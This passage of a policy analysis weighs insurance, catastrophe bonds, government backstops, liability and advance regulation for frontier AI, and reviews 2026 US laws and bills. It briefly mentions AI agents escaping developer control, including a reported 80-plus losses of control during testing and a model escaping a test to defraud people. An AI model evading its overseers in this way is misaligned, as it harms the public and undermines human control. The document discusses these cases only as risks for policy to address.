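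The bond would still do little to encourage an expensive safeguard. A safeguard that costs $1bn would save the developer $424m, including $400m it would save even without the bond by reducing the chance of losing its own assets. The developer would also get the discount only if the auditors recognised that the safeguard worked. If the coupon didn't depend on safety, the bond would spare the developer part of an accident's cost and weaken its reason to take care. Either way, investors bear the loss up to the value of the bond, the developer bears the rest until its money runs out, and the victims bear whatever remains.

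### A mutual and layers of cover

The developers could instead form a mutual insurer. They know more about frontier AI than bond investors do, and can judge a rival's explanations. They would bear the top loss up to the amount they had promised to contribute. Any loss above that amount would again fall on the responsible developer and then on the victims.

Members of a mutual insurer have a reason to watch one another, because one member's negligence can cost the others money. Reddy argues that this incentive helped bring about INPO, the nuclear operators' inspection body, although the operators created it only after the Three Mile Island accident.

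A mutual can also weaken each member's incentive to take precautions. Suppose five developers share all losses equally, and one could spend $50m on a precaution that would reduce the mutual's expected payments by $100m. Its share of that saving would be only $20m, so it would not buy the precaution. The mutual would have to require the precaution or cut the developer's premium by more than $50m for adopting it.

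A mutual doesn't solve the problem of correlated losses either, since a newly discovered attack could work against all its members' models at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore sketches a tower of cover, in which different groups pay for successive layers of a loss. Commercial insurers would cover the first layer, and mutuals, catastrophe bonds and government support would cover larger losses. The paper doesn't specify the size of each layer, but a hypothetical example shows how the losses from a $60bn disaster might be divided.

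| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $0.5bn | Commercial insurers | $0.5bn |
| Next $9.5bn | Developers' mutual | $9.5bn |
| Next $5bn | Catastrophe bond investors | $5bn |
| Everything above $15bn | Government | $45bn |

Each group cares only about losses in its own layer. The commercial insurers would lose $0.5bn whether the disaster cost $1bn or $60bn, so they would gain nothing from a precaution that reduced the damage from $60bn to $1bn, such as a faster way to shut down a spreading worm. The government would gain most from that precaution, but it is the furthest from the developer and probably knows the least about it. A tower can pay victims much more than any one insurer could, but somebody still has to act on behalf of those who cover the upper layers.

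### A government backstop

A government backstop is a state promise to pay losses above what companies and insurers can cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that a backstop would also encourage private insurers to offer more cover below that level, because they would know the most they could lose. The paper recommends arranging this before a disaster. It warns that an accident causing about $100bn of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars if insurers abruptly stopped covering AI and businesses stopped using it. Insurers withdrew from terrorism risk in this way after September 2001, but the size of the effect for AI is speculative.

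The American terrorism insurance programme is one available model. Under terms Congress set in 2019, an insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant types of cover. The government then pays 80% of the rest, until insured losses across the industry reach $100bn, and can later recover some of the money through a surcharge on policyholders. An insurer with $5bn of premiums that faced $11bn of claims would pay $3bn, and the government would pay $8bn. The insurer therefore still loses money as claims rise, but only 20 cents per dollar after the first $1bn.

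AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* draws a different lesson from the programme. The government collects data from insurers every year, including estimates of what they would lose in hypothetical attacks. Many insurers do not know how many policies depend on the same AI model, and a similar exercise for AI could show this. It would be worth doing even if the government never promised to cover any losses.

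How a backstop affects the developer's incentive to take care depends on the size of loss at which it starts paying and on how much it costs. In the invented example, the developer has $50bn and could cause a $500bn disaster. In the next table, the developer loses all its own money first and the government pays the remaining $450bn.

| Annual fee for the backstop | Developer's net result without safeguard | Developer's net result with safeguard |
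|---|---|---|
| None | +$3.5bn | +$2.9bn |
| Fixed fee of $2bn | +$1.5bn | +$0.9bn |
| Government's expected payment | −$1bn | +$2bn |

A free government backstop doesn't change the developer's choice. The developer already ignored the harm it couldn't pay for, so it still deploys without the safeguard, but taxpayers now bear the cost of that harm instead of the victims. A fixed fee doesn't make the developer buy the safeguard either, although a large enough fee would stop the deployment. If the fee equals the government's expected payment, buying the safeguard cuts the fee from $4.5bn to $0.9bn, so the developer's interests match society's.

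A backstop that started at a lower level of damages would be worse than none unless the government charged for the risk. If the government covered damages above $10bn, the safeguard would save the developer only $80m in expected damages, compared with $400m when all its assets are at stake.

Governments have rarely charged fees that reflect risk. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout points out that the US government set its fees for nuclear cover by multiplying each plant's maximum power by a fixed number. An operator could reduce its fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running it more carefully. A fee based on a model's computing power would have the same defect. Trout also doubts that an agency could estimate the risk well, because developers would know much more than the agency.

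He proposes surveying experts, including the developers' own, and rewarding them through a scoring method designed to favor honest answers. The average estimate would determine the fee. The survey could reveal knowledge that a regulator would otherwise miss. But the method works best when people answer independently, and a developer's employees would all know that lower estimates would save their company money. With billions of dollars at stake, the government would need many outside experts, who would know less.

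In September 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, published *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026). It proposes four interventions to build an American market for AI insurance, including a staged backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. If the backstop followed the original Act, the government would cover the top layer of losses, up to a limit. The nuclear industry later took over the government's layer, which had disappeared by 1982. The AI industry might be able to do the same, though only a handful of companies build frontier models, while dozens of reactors shared the nuclear layer.

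Allen wants insurance to speed up the adoption of AI, whereas Trout mainly wants it to prevent catastrophes. Cheaper cover will usually speed up adoption, because businesses that worry about losses will use AI more. It helps prevent catastrophes only if its price or conditions make developers more careful. If they don't, a subsidised backstop could raise the total harm because AI would be used more, even if each use was as safe as before.

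## Should liability replace rules set in advance, and what have governments chosen?

Insurance and a government backstop can pay victims, but someone still has to decide whether a developer should run a particular test, add a safeguard or cancel a deployment. Liability leaves that decision to the developer, while rules set in advance give part of it to public officials or inspectors they appoint. Economists have worked out when each approach does better. American politicians argued about the same choice throughout the autumn of 2026 but by December had enacted very little of what they proposed.

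### Shavell's four tests

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability with regulation by asking whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Knowledge matters because a regulator that misjudges a danger will forbid useful things or permit harmful ones. Under liability, a company can act on what it knows. Frontier developers know far more about their models than officials do, and Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains why the gap is unusually wide. A safety agency can buy a car, crash it, and use public physics and engineering to interpret the result. No comparable science predicts what a large AI model will do. Developers keep their methods secret, and universities can't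 afford to build models of the same size to study. An outsider can send a chatbot test questions, but can't see how often real users ask similar things or whether the company later changes the model.

This favours liability. The government does know some things that developers don't, such as which weapons a terrorist group is trying to build. It could also compare confidential test results from rival developers, but it would have to get the results from them.

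Developers' limited ability to pay favours rules, at least for the largest harms. An official can require a safeguard against a $500bn disaster even if a developer with $50bn has little financial reason to buy it. Ramakrishnan adds that a company already facing ruin may become more reckless. Suppose a developer with $50bn expects a court to order it to pay $60bn. A safe plan would earn $5bn, still leaving the company bankrupt and its owners with nothing. A risky plan has a 30% chance of earning $40bn, leaving the owners with $30bn after paying the victims, and a 70% chance of causing a second disaster. The owners have nothing more to lose, so they prefer the risky plan. Ramakrishnan calls this gambling for resurrection, and worries that a developer in financial trouble would race even faster to build superhuman AI.

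Developers may escape lawsuits, which is another reason to set rules in advance. The victim of a scam email may never learn which model wrote it, and a near miss may not lead to a lawsuit. A rule that requires developers to filter out fraudulent requests applies whether or not anyone sues.

The cost of running each system depends on how many companies there are and how often accidents happen. Courts act only after someone claims to have suffered harm, whereas inspectors cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. But lawsuits are expensive. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, reports that only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the vaccine compensation programme. Inspecting a handful of frontier developers is fairly cheap, though inspecting every business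 that uses AI would cost far more. If inspecting the developers cost $100m a year, that would be a fiftieth of the $5bn of expected harm from the unsafe deployment in the invented example.

| Question | Ordinary accident at a business that uses AI | Catastrophe caused by a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The business, which favours liability | The developer, which favours liability |
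| Could the injurer pay? | Usually, which favours liability | No, which favours rules |
| Would victims sue? | Often, if the loss is large and traceable | Perhaps, but not over most near misses, which favours rules |
| Which system is cheaper to run? | Probably liability | Probably rules |

### Why the answer may be both

Developers know more about the risks than regulators do, but they cannot always pay for the harm they cause, so neither rules nor liability is likely to work well alone. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows formally that using both is generally better than using either alone. In the model, regulators make mistakes because they know too little about the risk, and liability is too weak because some injurers are never sued or cannot pay in full.

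A hypothetical example shows how liability and rules set in advance can complement each other. One developer has a dangerous model and another has a safer one, but the regulator can't tell which is which. Each developer could run a basic test that costs $50m and prevents $100m of expected harm. Each could also build a stronger containment system for $300m, which would prevent $1bn of expected harm from the dangerous model but only $100m from the safer one. Victims can recover 40% of their losses on average.

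| Policy | Who runs the basic test | Who builds the containment system | Net gain for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Neither | The developer of the dangerous model | $700m |
| Rule requiring the test, without liability | Both | Neither | $100m |
| Rule requiring both precautions, without liability | Both | Both | $600m |
| Liability and a rule requiring the test | Both | The developer of the dangerous model | $800m |

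Under liability alone, the basic test would save each developer only $40m in damages, so neither would spend $50m on it. A rule can require both to run the test, which is worthwhile for everyone. The containment system is worthwhile for only one of them, and liability gets that developer to build it even if the regulator doesn't know which model is dangerous.

The result depends on developers remaining liable even if they obey the rule. If the developer of the dangerous model could protect itself from lawsuits by running the basic test, it would not build the containment system, and society would lose the $700m gain. Few participants in the debate want liability to replace every rule. Even Weil, who wants to rely mainly on liability, supports compulsory insurance. They disagree more about how demanding the rules should be and whether obeying them should excuse a company from paying its victims.

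### Does liability discourage developers from looking for danger?

Shavell treats a developer's knowledge as a reason to prefer liability, but Ramakrishnan worries mainly that liability can give the developer a reason not to acquire it. If a company studies a danger, its records may help victims prove that its product caused their injuries. The records may also show that managers knew about the danger, which could expose the company to punitive damages. The company can present the same research as evidence that it was careful, but it can't be sure that a jury will agree.

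Suppose an agent has a hidden fault that will cause $500m of harm. A study would find the fault, and a $50m repair would then halve the harm. The next table compares two ways a court might react to the study, ignoring the study's cost.

| | No study | Study and repair, if the court sees proof of knowledge | Study and repair, if the court sees proof of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of repair | $0 | $50m | $50m |
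| Harm | $500m | $250m | $250m |
| Chance that victims win | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Expected damages | $100m | $150m | $25m |
| Developer's total cost | $100m | $200m | $75m |

The repair costs $50m and prevents $250m of harm, so society is better off if the developer does the study. The developer also benefits if the court will treat the study as a sign of care. If the court is more likely to treat it as an admission, the developer is better off not doing it.

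Ramakrishnan points out that lawsuits over toxic substances have created the same incentive for decades. But regulators in those industries can order companies to run tests and disclose the results, while American AI developers face much weaker requirements. Society also relies unusually heavily on AI developers to discover what their products might do, because they employ so many of the leading experts and because some of the worst dangers, such as AI systems evading human control, are still poorly understood.

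Strict liability would remove some of this problem, since victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. But evidence of carelessness could still increase the damages, and evidence that a particular model caused the harm would become even more valuable to victims, so developers would have more reason to avoid creating evidence of causation.

Ramakrishnan bases this argument on incentives and the experience of other industries, not on measurements of how AI developers behave. Developers publish a good deal about their models' dangers, and OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That counts against the idea that fear of lawsuits keeps developers silent. But OpenAI's disclosures could also help anyone suing it, which may make other developers less willing to disclose.

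### Can the law make developers look and report?

Governments could keep liability and also require disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already make large developers publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks. Legislatures could go further and protect companies and employees that report problems promptly.

Aviation offers a model for reporting AI dangers. American pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. Federal law also keeps accident investigators' conclusions out of damages suits, although victims can still use the underlying facts. An AI developer could similarly report a dangerous test result in confidence. A court would not admit the report, but victims could demand the logs of what the model did.

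Hadfield proposes a registry that would work partly in this way. Before deploying one of its most advanced models in a country, a developer would tell only the government about the model's size, training data, testing and known dangers. The developer would face penalties for leaving out any of this information. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a worker may legally work in the country. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model.

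A registry would let officials see what developers know. But a duty to report only known dangers would give a developer another reason not to discover them. The law would also have to require testing, and someone would have to decide whether the tests were good enough, which would amount to setting rules in advance. Keeping reports confidential can also deprive victims of evidence they need.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures change the penalties instead. A developer that harmed someone could owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, the executives of such a company could owe compensation personally. Executives could also be personally liable if their company had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the disaster.

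In the table, extra damages of more than $100m for failing to study the fault would make the study worthwhile, even if the court used its findings against the developer. But victims would collect only if they won, so with a 20% chance of winning, the extra award would have to exceed $500m. Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes can overcome the incentives that liability creates, especially when a disaster would bankrupt the developer anyway. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and must give independent experts or officials the power to check before anyone is hurt.

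This is a change from his position in 2024, when he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He thought then that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now believes they are emerging, while understanding of AI safety is still at an early stage.

### The case against a regulator

Regulators also have serious weaknesses, the first of which is ignorance. If only developers know how their models behave, officials will find it hard to say what developers should do. Hadfield finds signs of this in several governments' rules. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to have a system for managing risk, but leaves much of the detail to private standards bodies led by industry. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump repealed, required some developers to report the results of safety tests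 but didn't specify which tests to run. China's 2024 draft security standard was more specific, requiring a model to correctly answer a certain percentage of a standard set of questions. A model could presumably do that and still be dangerous in ways the questions don't cover.

Regulators are also slow. Ball points out that several laws and proposals identified frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them. Developers then found ways to make models much more capable with extra training at the end, and some of these models fell below the thresholds even though they were plainly at the frontier. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, so that the rules also covered its internal systems and research practices.

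Finally, an industry may capture its regulator, meaning that officials come to serve the companies they oversee instead of the public. Hadfield lists causes including campaign donations, officials' hopes of working for the industry later, and their dependence on the companies for information. A captured regulator may be too lenient, or it may write rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

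These are good reasons to doubt that an agency could specify every safeguard in advance, but they are weaker objections to requiring independent tests or incident reports, which would give officials some of the knowledge they lack. Judges and juries also lack this knowledge, and must learn about the technology from experts whom the two sides pay.

### Dean Ball's bargain

Ball, a policy analyst, proposes that private inspectors set the safety standards and that developers who follow them receive legal protection. When he made the proposal, he was a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813.

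He accepts that a developer should be liable if its model escapes from a test and defrauds people, but he objects to making developers pay when customers misuse their models. A telephone company does not have to compensate the victims of fraud committed by phone, and he thinks AI will similarly become a foundation for other activities. He imagines a world where humans think like apes until one of them finds a spring whose water gives people intelligence. If sellers of the water had to pay for every harm people later did with their intelligence, none would stay in business for long.

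The comparison is weaker for an AI model that can recognise an illicit request and refuse it. A model could also write a fraudster's script, which a telephone company does not do. Ball includes monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards that a frontier developer should provide. He also acknowledges that telephone and electricity companies are heavily regulated, so his examples support replacing liability with oversight rather than simply removing it.

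He also has a more practical objection, that victims tend to sue whoever has the most money. He gives the example of Manus, an agent sold by a Chinese start-up and built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus hurt an American, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, even if the start-up was mainly at fault. Juries also award very different sums for similar injuries, and a single bad ruling could disrupt the whole American industry.

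Economic theory gives this concern some support. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that when courts make mistakes, fear of unpredictable lawsuits can stop companies from doing useful things. It may then be better to check safety in advance and reduce or remove liability for companies that meet the standard. This works only if the advance check is reasonably accurate.

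Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards. A developer could choose one of them and submit to yearly audits. While it remained certified, nobody could sue it in tort for harm caused by someone else's misuse of its models. It would lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for accidents with its own internal systems and for breaking other laws, such as consumer protection laws.

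Suppose misuse of a model would cause $1bn of harm a year, and victims could recover 30% of it. The table compares a demanding overseer with a lenient one.

| | No plan | Demanding overseer | Lenient overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's spending on precautions | $0 | $150m | $10m |
| Harm from misuse | $1,000m | $600m | $980m |
| Damages the developer pays | $300m | $0 | $0 |
| Developer's total cost | $300m | $150m | $10m |
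| Loss left with victims | $700m | $600m | $980m |

Liability alone would not make the developer take the $150m precautions, because they would reduce the damages it owed by only $120m. The developer would take them in exchange for full protection from liability. Victims as a group would then lose less than before, even though none of them could recover anything. But anyone who could have won a lawsuit would be worse off if the misuse still hurt them. Victims could usually claim only from a criminal who had spent the money or could not be found.

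With the lenient overseer, the developer saves $290m a year and the victims lose $280m more. The developer would therefore choose this overseer if nothing stopped it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued mortgage bonds similarly chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed.

Ball's main safeguard is to let the commission revoke an overseer's licence for negligence. Every developer certified by that overseer would then lose its protection, including those that had caused no harm. In the example, a year without protection would expose a developer with the lenient overseer to $294m of damages. Choosing the lenient overseer over the demanding one saves the developer $140m, so the threat of revocation would deter that choice only if the chance of revocation were more than about 48% a year. If the developer lost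 protection for three years, the chance would need to be more than about 16%.

Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument. The commission might hesitate to revoke a licence, because doing so could expose several of the country's most important companies to lawsuits at once. Unless the commission could remove protection for past harm, the victims whose losses revealed the problem would still receive nothing.

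Ball also suggests limiting how many of an overseer's staff can come from the AI industry and requiring staff to sell their shares in developers. To help victims, he would consider a weaker liability shield for developers. Protection might end once an incident caused $500m of property damage or a certain number of deaths. Or a court might presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims try to prove otherwise. The second version would preserve more of the developer's reason to exceed the overseer's minimum, though Ball expects that some companies would then choose not to join.

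### Regulatory markets

Ball took much of his plan from regulatory markets, an idea Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Unlike Ball's plan, Hadfield's would require developers to hire a licensed private regulator and obey it, or face penalties. The reward for compliance is permission to operate, so the plan doesn't need a liability shield.

The government would set the result it wanted and leave the method to the private regulators. It might require, for example, that an AI model not make it easier for a terrorist to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do. Competing regulators would design tests for this and apply them to their clients' models. The government would check the regulators' work and could suspend or cancel their licences.

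Hadfield compares this with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. It has a monopoly, but she wants several regulators to compete. Competition would give them a reason to invent cheaper and better tests, and private investment could pay for research that a public agency cannot afford. The government could also close one regulator without leaving the industry unsupervised.

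She recognises that private regulators would want to please their clients, but argues that a regulator that failed to meet the government's goals would lose all its business. She thinks capture would probably be no more likely than with a public agency, and perhaps less. The system would depend on the government's ability to supervise the regulators.

Officials' ability to judge regulators is most doubtful for catastrophes. They could judge a regulator of self-driving cars by counting crashes, because there are enough of them to compare. They couldn't judge a regulator of frontier AI by counting AI-assisted pandemics, because several years without one would not show that the regulator's tests were good. They would have to examine the tests directly, which requires much of the expertise that the plan tries to find outside government. There are also so few frontier developers that losing one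 client could ruin a regulator, which would make it hard for the regulator to be strict.

### What California enacted

SB 813 put part of this idea into law in September 2026. As the bill stood in January, a state commission would have appointed private organisations to certify AI models, according to an official summary from that month, Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The summary also quotes an estimate of what a rebuttable presumption, a rule that a court must assume something until a party disproves it, would cost the courts. The bill's opponents included business groups and the state's association of lawyers for injured consumers. TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that the bill did not offer clear incentives.

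The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains no liability shield and no such presumption. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failure to follow a standard does not by itself make a company liable. The law also does not require any developer to hire one of the organisations before deploying a model.

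Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the law the first of its kind in the country and says it takes effect on 1 January. But a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will choose and supervise the independent verification organisations, so companies may have to wait another year before there are any approved ones to hire. The organisations may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result.

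This avoids the main danger of a shield, because a careless developer can't escape a lawsuit by pointing to a certificate. But it gives developers much less reason to take part than Ball's plan does. A favourable audit might help persuade a jury, but victims' lawyers could use a critical one to find the developer's failings. Companies that already expect a good result are the most likely to volunteer, and Ramakrishnan's problem remains for the others.

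### The dispute in Washington

By early December 2026, the federal debate had led to speeches, promises and drafts, but no general law on frontier AI liability. The table separates the main proposals and statements from enacted state laws.

| Measure | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York | Enacted | Developers must publish safety plans |
| SB 813 in California | Enacted | Voluntary audits, without a shield |
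| White House accord | Signed by companies, but voluntary | Promises of internal controls and outside audits |
| Treasury's opposition to liability shields | Stated by officials | No change in the law |
| Illinois bill backed by OpenAI | Proposed | Would limit liability for harm caused with AI |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in Congress | Would require safety plans and outside review |
| Anthropic's bill | Private draft | Would set federal safety rules and let a court stop a release |

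Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that the government should not give AI companies a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". He argued that making creators liable for what they build is the best way to guarantee safety. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that he also warned against regulatory capture by the largest companies, which he thinks would stop innovation.

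The companies had asked for different things. OpenAI had supported the Illinois bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for slower development and asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety while the industry worked on voluntary standards. Letting rivals discuss safety is very different from excusing them from liability for harm their models cause, though a badly written waiver could do both.

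A week later, *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quoted Bessent as saying that companies could not both warn of a 10% chance of extinction and ask the government to remove their liability. This is a fair reply to a company that wants to keep the profits from a risk and pass on the losses. But liability fails as a safety policy in the case he chose, because nobody could sue after an extinction.

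By October, liability had become the administration's main answer to calls for new safety rules. Eastland reports that Bessent and David Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better than new regulation, and that Trump said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand. But legal experts told her that existing laws on cybersecurity and defective products might be too weak. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, said it was still unsettled whether developers are legally responsible for preventing their models from contributing to harm.

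The administration has limited power to decide when developers are liable, because state courts and legislatures make most American tort law. A federal official can't make a negligence claim succeed by saying that developers ought to pay. A president who wanted to rely mainly on liability would need Congress to give victims stronger claims. Refusing to shield developers from liability only preserves current law, including its gaps for economic losses, untraceable harm and disasters that a company can't pay for.

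On 29 September, Trump signed a White House accord with six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies promised to have internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, but nobody can force them to keep these promises. The accord might still have some effect through directors' insurance, as Sacks suggested, if executives feared losing their cover for ignoring a reported danger.

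The accord could also matter in ordinary lawsuits. Ramakrishnan argues that when developers make public safety promises to a government, courts have some reason to hold them to a legal duty of care. The government sought those promises partly to protect the public, and may have passed fewer rules because it received them. He admits that imposing such a duty would extend existing law. He was writing about earlier promises, but the same reasoning would apply to the accord.

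### Shields and rules in draft

In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill to shield AI developers from suits over their software's mistakes if they disclosed how their systems worked. According to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*, doctors, lawyers and other professionals who used the software would remain responsible for their own errors, and reckless developers would get no protection. The bill would put the loss on a professional who could check the work. This is sensible if the disclosure reveals the fault, but a doctor is unlikely to find a rare defect by reading a general description of the model.

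Liability protection can last for decades, as Section 230 has for online services since 1996. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, credit it with making the modern internet possible but blame it for letting platforms spread disinformation and harm children's mental health. They say courts only recently began to find ways around it. They want Congress both to declare AI companies responsible for their products and to pass rules against catastrophic risks.

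Other drafts would make suing easier. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn published one that would let victims bring negligence and strict liability claims against developers for physical, financial, reputational or psychological harm. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), it would also repeal Section 230 after two years and cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. Those terms might include the liability caps in developers' standard contracts. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that in October a House Democrat released another draft to help victims sue.

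Anthropic's draft instead proposes rules set in advance. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a federal law that would make the largest developers test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and would have to tell the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill. These requirements address Ramakrishnan's complaint that developers have too little reason to look for danger and report it.

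To stop a model, the government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1bn in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model's release or use. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

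These thresholds only determine when a model can be stopped, so a person who lost $5,000 to a scam would get no compensation from this procedure. A slow decline in public trust would never trigger it. The procedure has an advantage over liability for catastrophes, because a court could act before the developer caused a loss it couldn't pay for. But the government would carry the burden of proof and would depend heavily on the evaluators to discover the danger in time. A judge might also struggle to decide what counts as a foreseeable, near-term risk when nobody can predict what a new model will do.

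Both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would replace some state rules with federal ones. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. It would also put the subjects covered by frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois under federal law. A single national rule would be simpler to follow, but if Congress made it weaker than the state laws it replaced, developers would in effect gain a partial shield. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican author of the wider package of AI bills, said in September that he hoped for a hearing on the act in November.

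The November elections changed who will decide AI policy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Democratic leaders had not agreed on a plan for AI by 1 December, and Trump can still veto what Congress passes. States may move faster. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and won the attorney general's office in five more states, and attorneys general can sue developers under existing law without waiting for Congress.
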